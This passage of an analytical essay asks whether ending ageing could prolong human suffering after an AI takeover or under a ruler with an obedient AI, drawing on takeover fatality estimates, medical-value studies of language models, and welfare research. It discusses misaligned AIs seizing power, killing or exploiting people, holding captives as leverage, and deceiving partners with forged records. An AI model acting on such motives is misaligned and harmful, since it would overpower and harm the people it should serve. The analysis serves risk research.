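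Tomasik's curve covers only near misses, and he leaves open whether they are worse overall than other outcomes. An AI with a distorted idea of sentience, for instance, might create far fewer sentient beings, though that would not help people who already exist. He does not tell people to stop working on alignment, but he thinks research on how to avoid near misses would probably achieve more than simply increasing or reducing the usual alignment research.

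### Would a little caring be enough?

Ryan Greenblatt doubts that an AI takeover would kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive at the time would die, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. Many people who fear losing control of AI do expect it to kill everyone, which would leave nobody to suffer for centuries.

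His main argument is that AIs would give up very little by sparing people. AIs that did not care about people at all would kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion, perhaps by boiling the oceans. Sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a tiny motive to keep people alive could be enough.

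Greenblatt puts the chance that the AIs would have at least a tiny motive to spare people at about 85%. They might care a little, or others might reward them for it. He thinks there is a 20% chance that this motive would not be enough, for instance because the AIs were impatient, were racing one another, or never got round to such a minor priority. That leaves about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motive. Most of his estimated extinction risk comes from industrial expansion (15%), with about 4% from AIs that actively want to kill people and 5% from killing during the takeover.

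These are one person's guesses, and others disagree sharply. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He thinks humans are unlikely to die passively as industry expands around them, because they would fight back. On his view, if humanity survives a takeover, nearly everyone alive at the time may live under AI control.

Greenblatt's estimates give little information about how the survivors would live. He notes that an AI with only a very small motive to keep humans alive might still destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. His figure for deaths also includes people whom an AI altered without their informed consent in ways they would consider as bad as death or worse, so some of the people he counts as dead could be alive and suffering. He adds in a footnote that outcomes other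 than death could be equally bad or worse, but he gives no probability for them.

An AI that spared people would not necessarily extend their lives. One reader of the notes, who put the chance of an AI caring even slightly about humans at no more than 10–15%, described how such an AI might weigh outcomes. It loses one point for every human it kills, and gains 10 points if humans get a star to use as they like or 1,000 if it uses the star itself. With eight billion points at stake, it would slow its expansion to avoid killing people, but would give them only enough to stay alive and "plausibly happy". It would lose no points if everyone died of old age, so its captives might have bad lives, but of ordinary length. An AI would radically extend lives only if it cared about people dying, and not just about killing them.

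In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI caring a little about humans would not be enough to save us, because its preferences would affect one another. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive if they could. Similarly, an AI that liked having humans around would probably want to change them in some ways. It might preserve something called humanity, but the people alive today would not survive as they are.

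This is a serious objection to the idea that an AI would hold today's people for centuries. It is a weaker objection to the broader fear of long bad lives, because several of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples of caring gone wrong involve such lives. In one, an AI builds a small world that grants people's spiteful and vengeful wishes as well as their kinder ones, and the world fills with cruelty. In another, it digitises everyone's brain and puts the copies in a simulated environment without interfering. The first people to master that environment then rule it as dictators until the stars die out. Yudkowsky and Soares say these are not predictions, and they don't expect AI to start down this path at all.

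Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Greenblatt more about whether an AI would care in the right way than about how much it would have to care. They accept that a tiny amount of care would be enough if it were precisely the right kind, but they think that is a very narrow target. Optimists point out that humans, our one example of a highly intelligent species, often care a little about what weaker creatures want, and don't merely want them to exist. Pessimists answer that an AI that picked up a little human kindness could equally pick up a little spite or desire for power. That seems possible but less likely, since developers reward models for being kind to people and an AI would gain little from spite during training.

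The argument that an AI could keep humans alive with few of its resources applies at least as well to their welfare. An AI able to keep eight billion people alive would need very little more to make them comfortable, so one that cared even slightly about how people felt would probably treat them decently, unless a stronger preference got in the way. For slight caring to lead to long misery, the AI would have to care whether people live but be completely indifferent to how they live, or have some other use for their suffering. Caring only about survival would be a strange thing to learn from human writing, in which concern for survival and concern for welfare nearly always appear together. It could happen if a developer wanted a clear target, and might well choose deaths because they are easier to count than misery.

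### How today's models weigh survival

Researchers can use medical advice to check whether language models have learned to value patients' wishes and quality of life as well as survival. The results are weak evidence about a superintelligence, because the models only give advice, usually choosing between options a doctor would recognise, and can't stop a patient from ignoring it. An AI could also give excellent answers about patients' wishes even if its own goals didn't include respecting them.

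*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared how 12 models and 25 US physicians responded to the same 50 dilemmas. Each had two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each model or physician gave to four values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing the patient good, avoiding harm, and justice. Eight of the models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The other four, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave the patient's wishes only 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

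Overriding a patient's wishes is one step in how a survival term goes wrong, so the result for those four models is not reassuring. But survival was not one of the four values, so the models may have overridden patients to spare them pain as often as to prolong their lives. The weights also depend on how the options are labelled. When other physicians relabelled which values each option served, only 2 of the 12 models kept the same ranking of all four values, though GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 remained among the furthest from the physicians.

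The models' consistency may matter more for custody, because a patient who disagrees with one doctor can look for another, whereas someone in the custody of a single AI would get the same answer each time. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option, yet most models gave nearly the same answer every time. Chandak and colleagues also rewrote the value-laden parts of each case to favor the other option. Across three models, this changed only 23% of the recommendations, compared with 3% when the researchers asked again without changing the case.

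Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested more directly how models weigh length of life against quality of life. He gave four models a cancer case and a cardiology case, and added a sentence about what the patient wanted. In one version the patient cared more about quality of life than its length, and in another the patient wanted to live as long as possible, even with a heavy burden of treatment. The models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was on a scale from 1 to 5. They acknowledged the patient's wishes every time, but across all the preferences Basu tested, their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible change.

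Asking for a longer life moved the ratings more clearly than asking for a better one. Basu reports both effects as significant, but the effect of asking for quality narrowly misses the threshold he set for multiple comparisons. The difference could reflect a bias towards survival, but a simpler explanation is that two of the four models started at 2 on the scale, so they could become more aggressive by three points but less aggressive by only one. The study, which Basu presents as a pilot, can't separate these explanations because it used only two cases, ran each once and relied on ratings that the models gave themselves.

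Developers can also instruct a model to weigh survival against other things. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explores AI agents that help people plan for medical decisions they may later be unable to make. The agent is instructed to consider the person's way of life, their goals for care, and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. It then gives its reasons and predicts, yes or no, whether the person would choose CPR. A system like this treats survival as something a person may reasonably turn down. But its answer is still a prediction, and it can stand in for consent only if it is right.

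## Keeping people alive for other ends

An AI that placed no value on human survival could still keep people alive as workers, research subjects, hostages or something to trade. A person in command of an obedient AI might also want subjects to rule or enemies to punish. For someone who no longer ages, the danger depends partly on whether the motive requires keeping that particular person alive or could be satisfied with a replacement, copy or record. It also depends on whether the motive requires suffering, and whether it would last once the AI had better ways to achieve the same end.

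### Work, until machines do it better

An AI that had just taken power would probably still need people to run mines, power stations and chip factories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Damon Binder, 2026) gives a rough idea of how long, although it is about an economy that automates itself, not about captive workers. Binder assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, but no other new technology. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Building tens of millions of robots would take a few years, and factories might hire more people in the meantime.

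Some tasks might be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Binder estimates from US industrial data that a fully automated economy would double its output roughly every year. At that rate, 20-fold growth would take between four and five years, and he expects engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then.

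Suppose an AI needed workers for ten years on average, so that the need ended at a rate of 0.1 a year. Their forced labour would then end, whether the AI released them or killed them. In the three-rate model, stopping ageing would lengthen that labour only from 8.0 to 9.9 years on average. The transition could take longer. Nesov's online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that early AIs might halt work on smarter successors, perhaps for decades, until they knew how to make them safe. One reader thought this unlikely and expected any such AI to favour faster progress. But even a 30-year pause would fit within an ordinary lifetime.

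After the transition, a capable AI should be able to find substitutes for human labour. Likewise, the suffering of farmed animals adds nothing to their meat, and anyone who could grow the same meat more cheaply without animals would have no commercial reason to keep them. In the film *The Matrix*, machines use imprisoned people as a source of energy, but machines that advanced could surely build a better one, such as a fusion reactor. On this argument, people exploited by an AI are more likely to face extinction than centuries of exploitation.

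Farming also shows how much harm can happen before a substitute arrives. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. But farming doesn't lengthen lives. A chicken raised for meat lives only weeks, because hatching another costs less than feeding one that has stopped growing. An AI might find it more efficient to keep people alive than to replace them, because they take about 20 years to raise and train. If it needed human workers forever, it would have a reason to stop them ageing, unless it could copy their minds using fewer resources.

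### Survival without power

Nesov points out that the species people drive to extinction are the ones that take a lot of resources to preserve, while the animals people treat worst are the ones they extract value from. A technologically mature superintelligence would have nothing to extract from humanity, so it would have no reason to mistreat people for profit, but people would still be at risk of extinction.

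Like Greenblatt, Nesov thinks a little goodwill could be enough to prevent that. He compares it to how people would probably feel about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they wouldn't want to destroy or mistreat if sparing it were safe and took few resources. He thinks the likely result is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives on a tiny share of the universe's resources and never regains control.

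Such lives need not be miserable. A superintelligence would have limited matter and computation, but it would have the skill to make the most of whatever share it gave people. Nesov therefore expects that people would lack little besides power. Their lives could still be extremely long, though a smaller share of matter and energy would eventually limit them.

Readers of the essay doubted that the arrangement was stable. One thought that people would die out if AIs valued them slightly less, and would have a real say if AIs valued them slightly more. Another observed that people kept alive by someone else don't get to choose what their existence means. The second objection is more relevant here, because a person in custody could be well fed and healthy and still live a life they would never have chosen.

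### People as evidence

An AI might also keep people alive to learn from them. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes how advanced civilisations might run detailed simulations of evolving life, perhaps to predict how aliens they have not met would behave. If the simulations were detailed enough to contain minds, those minds could suffer. The experimenters might leave the suffering in place because removing it would make the results less accurate or take effort. The Center compares this to animal testing and to experiments on people who never consented.

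Very little of this research would need people who are alive today. Copies make better subjects than originals because an experimenter can start two copies from the same state, change one condition and compare them. Repeatedly resetting a copy would produce many short periods of suffering, which might add up to a great deal, but no copy would remember more than one. Keeping the same person alive for centuries would be useful mainly for studying long lives, such as how five hundred years of isolation affects memory.

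The AI would also learn less from each extra subject. Quadrupling a sample from 10,000 people to 40,000 only halves the margin of error in an average. Once the AI had good records and an accurate model of human minds, it could answer most further questions without keeping anyone alive. But an AI that valued certainty without limit might keep running experiments to settle ever smaller doubts. Even then, it would probably keep only a small number of people, real or simulated, and it would need them to suffer only if it was studying suffering.

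### People as something to trade

A reader of Nesov's essay suggested that an AI might preserve humans to demonstrate its trustworthiness to aliens, to the owners of a simulation it might be living in, or to its own future versions. This motive could last far longer than the need for workers. Nesov estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, so an AI spreading through them might go a very long time before meeting anyone.

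Whether the superintelligence kept the same people alive would depend on what its partner wanted. Nesov notes that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and later rebuild humanity from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs posing as the first human society. That might satisfy a partner who cared only that humanity existed. A partner who wanted evidence that the superintelligence was trustworthy would be harder to satisfy, because killing people and replacing them is a poor way to show that it treats the weak well.

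For the same reason, making the captives miserable would usually work against the AI's aims. Anyone who values human survival probably also wants people to live decently, so suffering would reduce what a partner would give for the captives or undermine what the AI was keeping them to prove. An AI that could deceive its partner with forged records of centuries of human happiness could probably fake the humans as well, and would then save resources by keeping none. Long suffering would require a partner who checked that humans were alive but ignored how they lived, such as one who only wanted a living specimen of every species.

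### People as leverage

A hostile AI could gain by holding people whom another powerful agent wants to protect, because that agent will make concessions to keep them safe. Making those people suffer can then be useful to the hostile AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AIs with different goals might create suffering as a tactic when they fail to reach a compromise, even if none of them wants suffering for its own sake. An agreement would leave all sides better off, but AIs might still fail to reach one, just as people fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

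An agent making a threat would normally prefer not to carry it out. Its captives could therefore live fairly well for a long time, with the threatened harm occurring only if bargaining failed or the agent wanted to show that it was serious. The agent would also have a reason to prevent any escape, including by death, since a dead captive is useless as a hostage. If the other side cares about particular people, the agent has to keep those people alive, and life extension lets it do so. If the other side cares about suffering in general, newly created minds would work equally well as hostages, and people now alive would face no special danger.

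The motive lasts only until the conflict ends or the other side stops responding. Powerful AIs might settle their disputes quickly because they could check each other's promises better than governments can, but nobody knows how such negotiations would go. A stalemate between two agents that never age could last for centuries, and people held captive because of it could be held for just as long.

### Rulers who no longer need their people

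An AI that obeys its owner perfectly would prevent many of the accidents that alignment researchers worry about, but the outcome would then depend on what the owner wanted. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them. Full automation would end that need. Binder compares the result to a state that gets its money from oil and can ignore its people. A ruler in this position would no longer have the main economic reasons for exploiting people or the main political reasons for treating them well.

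Some rulers would want subjects anyway, for admiration or the pleasure of giving orders. New generations could supply most of that, although a ruler might be attached to particular courtiers or old rivals. He also wouldn't need to make his subjects miserable to rule them. Binder thinks everyone could have the living standards of a wealthy American within about a decade of full automation. Bad lives under such a ruler would come mostly from neglect or from the restrictions that keep subjects obedient. These bad lives could last as long as his rule, and an ageless ruler guarded by an AI might never lose power.

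Punishment is different because it targets particular people and is meant to be unpleasant. A dictator could keep a few dissenters alive in prison as a permanent warning to everyone else. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires, and that dictators might use disproportionate punishments to display their power.

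The substitution argument applies to deterrence but not to retribution. A ruler whose AI can detect and stop every act of disobedience has little need to frighten anyone, and if he does want frightening examples, he can stage them. But someone who wants a particular enemy to suffer for what they did will not be satisfied by a simulation of a stranger, and no technology can give him what he wants without the suffering.

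### Longer lives, longer sentences

Philosophers have already discussed life extension as a punishment, with no superintelligence involved. Rebecca Roache wrote *Enhanced punishment* (2013) on the day a British court gave life sentences to the mother and stepfather of a four-year-old boy they had abused and murdered. She called the thirty-year minimum term "almost laughably inadequate" and asked how technology could make such punishments more severe without making them inhumane. One possibility she considered was extending an offender's life so that a life sentence would last several hundred years.

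She also argued that prisons need to keep inmates fairly content to protect their staff, and that robot guards would remove this limit. The philosopher David Wallace replied that there had been a great deal of cruelty in real prisons despite their human guards. He also pointed out that whips and starvation diets need no new technology, and that a society which rejects them has already given up on making offenders suffer as much as their victims.

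Her most extreme possibility was to upload a prisoner's mind and run it a million times faster, so that the prisoner served 1,000 years in eight and a half hours. She doubted that philosophers would settle whether the upload was the same person. If it was, the sentence would need no life extension, and it would leave almost no time for a rescue or a change of heart. A prisoner with a 2% chance of amnesty each year would have about a one in 50,000 chance of receiving it during those eight and a half hours.

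Fight Aging!'s *And Now For Something Reprehensible* (2013) objected to the post on behalf of people who want to end ageing, and warned that states soon apply methods devised for the worst offenders to anyone without power or influence. The controversy grew much larger in March 2014, after the magazine *Aeon* interviewed Roache and her colleagues Anders Sandberg and Hannah Maslen. The Daily Mail wrongly described her as a scientist, and the story spread that she was leading a team to develop these punishments, as The Long and Short's *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment* recounts. Someone on Twitter compared her to Josef Mengele, and a blog commenter proposed extending Roache's own life on the rack. CathNews' *Biotechnology could let us extend convicts’ lives indefinitely* (2018) still called her group a team of scientists.

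In *The future of punishment*, Roache replied that she endorsed none of the methods. She wanted to examine them before governments adopted them unthinkingly, and to see what they implied for retributivists, who hold that punishment should impose a deprivation in proportion to the crime. She said she was undecided about retribution but certainly did not believe in retribution alone. Ari Schulman, in The New Atlantis, rejected the distinction between considering an idea and promoting it, because her original post gave many reasons for the punishments and almost none against. His criticism is fair, and Roache herself later called the post unusually emotional, but the post's one-sidedness is not good evidence that she wanted anyone to carry out the punishments.

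In her clarification, she also questioned whether longer sentences would be harsher. Many American prisoners on death row appeal to have their sentences commuted to life imprisonment, which suggests they prefer a long time in prison to an early death. Giving such a prisoner centuries more of life might be a favour. Luke Davies disagreed in Practical Ethics' *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, calling such sentences grossly inhumane and predicting that many prisoners would stop finding life worth living.

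Life extension could make punishment harsher even if nobody wants it to. In a comment under the 2013 post, Sandberg noted that some courts already hand down sentences far longer than a human life, which prisoners escape by dying. If life extension became a right, prisoners could live long enough to serve those sentences. With Bostrom's life expectancy of 1,400 years, about half of the prisoners with a 1,000-year sentence would live to complete it. Refusing them the treatment might not be an acceptable solution, since Practical Ethics' *Lifespan Enhancement and Punishment* reports the suggestion that this could amount to denying them medical care.

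A retributivist has to keep punishment proportionate to the crime, but a proportionate sentence could still be very long. In part of an *Aeon* interview quoted in Gawker's *In the Future, Jail Will Be Eternal Life in an "Artificial Hell"*, Roache said it was hard to think of a crime that would justify eternal imprisonment. Even one life term for Hitler for each person killed in the Second World War would be finite, though at thirty years for each of roughly 70 million dead, it would last about two billion years. The interview also raised the possibility that a prisoner aged 940 might no longer be the person who committed the crime at 40. A retributivist who accepted that would have to stop punishing at some point, but a vengeful ruler might continue anyway.

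Long prison sentences could also serve kinder purposes, such as reform. In *More cyborg justice*, Roache asked whether centuries in prison might reform people whom nobody can now reform, and whether it would be fair to hold them on the chance that it worked. A prison that really aimed at reform would release people once they had reformed, but it could still hold someone who never did for a thousand years.

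An obedient AI would make the greatest difference by carrying on when people would have stopped. An ageless prisoner with a 2% chance of amnesty each year would serve about 48 years on average. If the ruler had ordered the AI never to release the prisoner and nobody could cancel the order, the average would be 1,400 years, even if the ruler died in the first decade.

### Comparing the motives

| Motive | Does it need the same people? | Does it need suffering? | Does it last once the AI has better means? | Could it sustain long individual suffering? |
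| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour | Only if replacing or copying them costs more | No, a by-product | Probably not | Unlikely |
| Information | Rarely | Only when suffering is the subject | Mostly not | Only for a few people |
| Trade | Depends on the partner | No, usually a cost | Yes, perhaps for ages | Unlikely |
| Leverage | Only if the other side cares about particular people | Sometimes, when bargaining fails | As long as the conflict does | Yes |
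| Rule over subjects | Mostly not | No, a by-product of neglect or control | As long as the ruler wants it | Possibly |
| Deterrence | No | Only the appearance of it | Probably not | Unlikely |
| Retribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Retribution is the clearest danger to any one person, but it would probably harm far fewer people than neglect by a ruler no one could overthrow. It is also mainly a human motive, though training could accidentally favour vengefulness in an AI. An AI that kept people only because they were useful would have no grudge against them. Most of its captives would face a greater risk when they stopped being useful and it had no further reason to keep them alive.

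## Whether a very long life could stay worse than death

Stopping ageing multiplies suffering only if the extra years are worse than death and stay that way for centuries. Most of the evidence on either point comes from research on illness, because doctors and health economists have long had to ask whether more life is worth having. That evidence covers decades at most and is of little use for judging captivity.

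### Putting a number below zero

Health economists usually get quality weights by asking people to trade length of life for health, a method called time trade-off. For example, a person imagines living ten years with severe arthritis and says how many years in full health would be equally good. If the answer is seven, severe arthritis gets a weight of 0.7. This question can't produce a negative weight, because the lowest possible answer is zero years.

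Interviewers offer a different choice to measure states worse than death. In the version that *Introducing the composite time trade-off* describes, one life has ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state, and the other has only healthy years. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, gives the example of someone who finds the first life as good as five healthy years. That person would give up five healthy years to avoid ten bad ones, so each bad year counts as −0.5.

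The respondent has only ten healthy years to give up, so the weight can't fall below −1. Schneider points out that negative weights have no natural lower limit, and that researchers impose this one rather arbitrarily to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the average. The limit may do little harm in decisions about drug budgets, but it makes the method useless for measuring torture. If someone would sacrifice fifty healthy years to avoid ten years of torture, the weight should be −5, but it would be recorded as −1.

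The bad health states usually come from a questionnaire called EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version allows three answers to each question, which gives 243 possible states. Schneider reports that the British public's ratings put 84 of these, about a third, as worse than being dead, while the share in other countries ranges from 2% in Zimbabwe to 60% in Singapore.

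The share also depends heavily on how researchers ask, so the zero line is not a fixed point in nature. *Valuing health-related quality of life*, which gives weights for England based on a newer version of the questionnaire with five answers per question, puts only 5.1% of states below zero. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues) has since produced new weights from 1,200 interviews. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Alava and Wailoo, 2026) compares these with the weights from a 1993 survey. The value of the worst state has hardly changed, from −0.594 to −0.567, but the average across states has risen from 0.137 to 0.322. In *Does context matter?*, British respondents judged 12.2% of states worse than death when they had no further information, and 24.6% when they imagined having three months to live with limited support.

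EQ-5D also leaves out most of what could make life under a hostile AI bad. Suppose a prisoner with a young, healthy body sits alone in a cell in complete despair. She can walk and wash and has no pain, so she reports extreme problems only with her usual activities and her mood. Under the 1993 weights, those answers give her a score of 0.32 (this report's own calculation), well above the score of 0 assigned to death. If her captor also keeps her in extreme pain, the score drops to −0.07. By this measure, fifteen years of that would be about as bad as losing one healthy year, which is absurd.

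### Imagined states and actual lives

Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern conducted the survey of seriously ill patients that Sotala and Gloor cite. In 2015 and 2016 they interviewed 180 patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania who had illnesses such as advanced cancer, heart failure or severe lung disease. The patients rated a list of conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death".

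| Condition | Patients who rated it equal to or worse than death |
| --- | --- |
| Bowel and bladder incontinence | 68.9% |
| Needing a breathing tube to live | 67.2% |
| Needing care around the clock | 53.9% |
| Constant moderate pain | under 15% |
| Using a wheelchair | under 15% |
| Being unable to leave home | under 15% |

The higher figures come from HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* and the lower ones from Albert (2016), in *Worse than death?...Dependence*. They show that patients dreaded dependence on machines and other people far more than moderate pain. They don't show that most patients considered any of these conditions worse than death, because every figure combines "worse than death" with "neither better nor worse".

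Rubin herself warned against taking the ratings literally, in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post for CHIBE, a health economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. People who think about a single problem tend to forget the parts of life that would stay the same, and they are poor at predicting how they would feel about a condition they have never had.

Patients' views of their own lives look very different. In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) asked 414 patients to compare a year in their present health with a shorter time in excellent health. On average, the patients valued the year as much as 9.7 months in excellent health. For excellent health, 68.6% would give up at most one month, although only 30.7% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good. However, 6% would have traded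 the whole year for two healthy weeks or less. In *Health values of the seriously ill*, an earlier study of 1,438 patients with a projected six-month death rate of 50%, the average was somewhat lower, at just under nine months (0.73 of a year).

These results don't contradict Rubin's. Tsevat's patients had to be well enough for an interview, and many were presumably much healthier than someone on a breathing machine. The conventional trade-off also can't record values below zero, so some of the 6% may have been living in a state worse than death without being able to say so.

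The correlation between how much time patients would trade and how they rated their quality of life was only 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. Many people want to go on living for reasons that have little to do with how good their days are. Schneider mentions faith, meaning and family. A strong wish to live is therefore poor evidence that a life is pleasant, which matters if an AI can change that wish.

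### Judging another person's life

Tsevat and colleagues also asked the people who would make decisions for the patients if the patients could not. These surrogates were mostly spouses or adult children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*. They expected patients to give up more time than the patients would. The average gap was small, about two and a half weeks in a year, but one surrogate in five overestimated by three months or more.

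Strangers may wrongly judge a life to be worse than death. Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018), in *People in states worse than dead*, sent questionnaires to 10,000 Swedes aged 65 and over and got 6,611 usable replies. By the older British weights for health states, 115 respondents were in states worse than death. About 45% of that group described themselves as happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15% were very dissatisfied with their lives. When other Swedish researchers asked about 45,000 people to value the health they actually had, none of the resulting weights put a state below death. Schneider reports that even the worst possible state scored 0.34, on a scale where 0 represents death.

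Surveys like these probably make severe illness look better than it is, because people in the worst condition are the least able to answer them, and some who found life unbearable have already died. Even so, the 45% who reported being happy are hard to explain away. Outsiders seem to overestimate how many sick and disabled people have lives worse than death.

Schneider argues from this that only the person living in a health state may decide that it is worse than death, though he accepts that such states exist. He imagines Alice, who enjoys her life but is in a health state that the public weights at −0.1. A new treatment would let her live ten years longer at no extra cost. The standard calculation counts those years as a loss of one quality-adjusted life year, so it recommends against the treatment. A similar disagreement can arise in clinical care, where a family may dispute a clinician's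 assessment that a patient's life holds more suffering than benefit. *Surrogate Wars* uses the term "value-negative existence" for this assessment.

An AI that used the same weights as its definition of welfare would make errors in both directions. It would let Alice die, though she wants to live, and would keep the despairing prisoner alive because the prisoner scores 0.32. Greater intelligence would not help if the AI were maximising the wrong score. It could do better by asking people and believing them, which is also how human doctors could avoid most of these mistakes. Disabled people are often happier than others expect, but that is no reason to dismiss a particular person who says their life is unbearable.

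### Does misery last?

People don't judge very poor health as if each year in it were equally bad, which is what multiplying a quality weight by a number of years assumes. Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks*, interviewed 21 Australians about choices between lives of different length and quality. Almost half preferred a short time in a very poor state to immediate death, but also preferred a shorter time in it to a longer one. The point at which they would have had enough ranged from three months to two years. If these answers reflect how they would feel, a state that scores just above zero in a brief illness could score far below zero after a century.

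Adaptation makes it less likely that a very long life would stay worse than death. Psychologists once thought that people return to roughly their old level of happiness after almost any event, but surveys that follow the same people for years have weakened that view. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, Richard Lucas (2007) followed 679 Germans who became disabled, on average for about seven years before the disability began and seven years after. Their life satisfaction dropped and recovered very little. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) found more recovery in British data. People with moderate disabilities regained about half of the life satisfaction they had lost, and people with severe disabilities about 30%.

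Lucas and three colleagues (2004), in *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction*, used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 Germans. They found that people who lost their jobs also did not, on average, fully regain their former satisfaction, even after they found new work.

But a lasting loss differs from a lasting state worse than death. Someone who drops from 7 to 6 on a ten-point scale and stays there for life has lost something real but still has a life most people would want to keep. To find a negative weight that persists, we need to look at people in much more extreme conditions.

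Locked-in syndrome leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed, often able to communicate only by moving their eyes. For *A Survey on Self-Assessed Well-Being in a Cohort of Chronic Locked-In Syndrome Patients*, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011) asked 65 people to rate their well-being. Forty-seven said they were happy and 18, more than a quarter, said they were unhappy. Those who had lived with the condition longer tended to be happier, though most outsiders would expect the opposite. The long-term survivors may be happier partly because unhappy people are more likely to refuse treatment and die, which they could not do if a superintelligence kept them alive against their will.

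There is less evidence from captivity. In 2007, 310 Italian prisoners serving life sentences signed a letter asking the president to bring back the death penalty for them. The letter was partly a protest, so it doesn't show how many of them wanted to die. Still, they were in ordinary prisons, with visitors and other inmates for company.

Chronic pain is probably the best-studied kind of suffering that can last for decades. For *The Course of Chronic Pain in the Community* (2002), Alison Elliott and colleagues questioned people in north-east Scotland twice, four years apart. Of those who had chronic pain the first time, 79% still had it the second time. Many of them had fairly mild pain, and probably few were in a state worse than death, but the figure shows that such pain tends to go away slowly.

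The Scottish result also shows how little a few years of data reveal about centuries. If everyone has the same chance of recovering each year, having 79% still in pain after four years means a recovery rate of about 6% a year, and only 0.3% of the original group would still be in pain after a century. But if 28% of the group have a 30% chance of recovering each year and the other 72% never recover, 79% would still be in pain after four years and 72% after a century. Both assumptions fit the result equally well, and no study has followed anyone long enough to tell which is closer to the truth over a century.

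We also can't assume that people would adapt to their circumstances as they do now. Adaptation takes place in the brain, so an AI that can repair brains could presumably strengthen it or switch it off. An AI that aimed to make someone suffer could keep restoring their memory and mood to what they were on the first day. An AI that was indifferent to suffering might leave adaptation alone, in which case adaptation could be people's best protection.

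### Three hundred years at the age of 42

Philosophers have worried at least as much about boredom as about pain. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams took the standard example from a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir of life has kept Elina Makropulos at the age of 42 for 300 years. Nothing interests her any more, so she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. We want some things only on the assumption that we will be alive. A person may want to be free of toothache tomorrow without that giving them any reason to live until then. Other desires, which he called categorical, do give a person a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. Williams argued that anyone with a recognisable human character would eventually run out of categorical desires. If the person changed enough to acquire completely new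 ones, it would be unclear why their present self should care about that future.

John Martin Fischer (1994) replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* that many pleasures, such as music and good food, are repeatable if enough time passes in between. Donald Bruckner (2012), in *Against the Tedium of Immortality*, adds that people forget, that old desires revive after a rest, and that people keep inventing new things to do. These replies seem right about a free person with a varied life, but they are much weaker for someone confined to the same few rooms, with no new music and nobody new to meet.

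Even if Williams is right, tedium alone wouldn't produce the outcome feared here. A person with no categorical desires has no particular reason to go on living, which suggests a weight near 0. Suppose someone enjoys 200 years at a weight of 0.8 and then spends 1,200 years bored at −0.1. The total is 160 − 120 = +40, so the life as a whole is still worth having. At −0.2, the total would be −80. Boredom could therefore make a very long life bad, but only if the person can't choose to die, as Elina did.

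### The same person a thousand years on

Forgetting is a good cure for boredom, but it weakens a person's connection to their own past. In *Survival and Identity*, David Lewis (1976) discussed Methuselah, who lives for 969 years and whose memories and character slowly change. Lewis supposed for the sake of argument that no mental connection lasts for more than 137 years. On his account, Methuselah's life then contains many overlapping people, none of whom lasts longer than that. If this is correct, 1,400 years of continuous suffering would be spread across many people, and none of them would suffer for the whole period.

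Counting one long life as the lives of several people is little comfort, because the total suffering stays the same. It does matter if suffering is worse when concentrated in one life. Under the prioritarian formula used earlier, in which badness grows with the number of bad years to the power of 1.5, one life of 1,400 bad years is about three times as bad as ten separate lives of 140. Anyone who counts the long life as ten people's lives should therefore consider it less bad, though still terrible.

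Losing our memories also probably wouldn't free us from fear of the suffering that came afterwards. In an earlier paper, *The Self and the Future* (1970), Williams imagined being told that he would be tortured tomorrow, and then that he would first lose all his memories. The second piece of news doesn't make the first less frightening. If anything, it is one more thing to dread. And constant misery might change a person less than a normal life would, since someone who has the same terrible day a hundred thousand times has little new to remember.

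### Refusing more life

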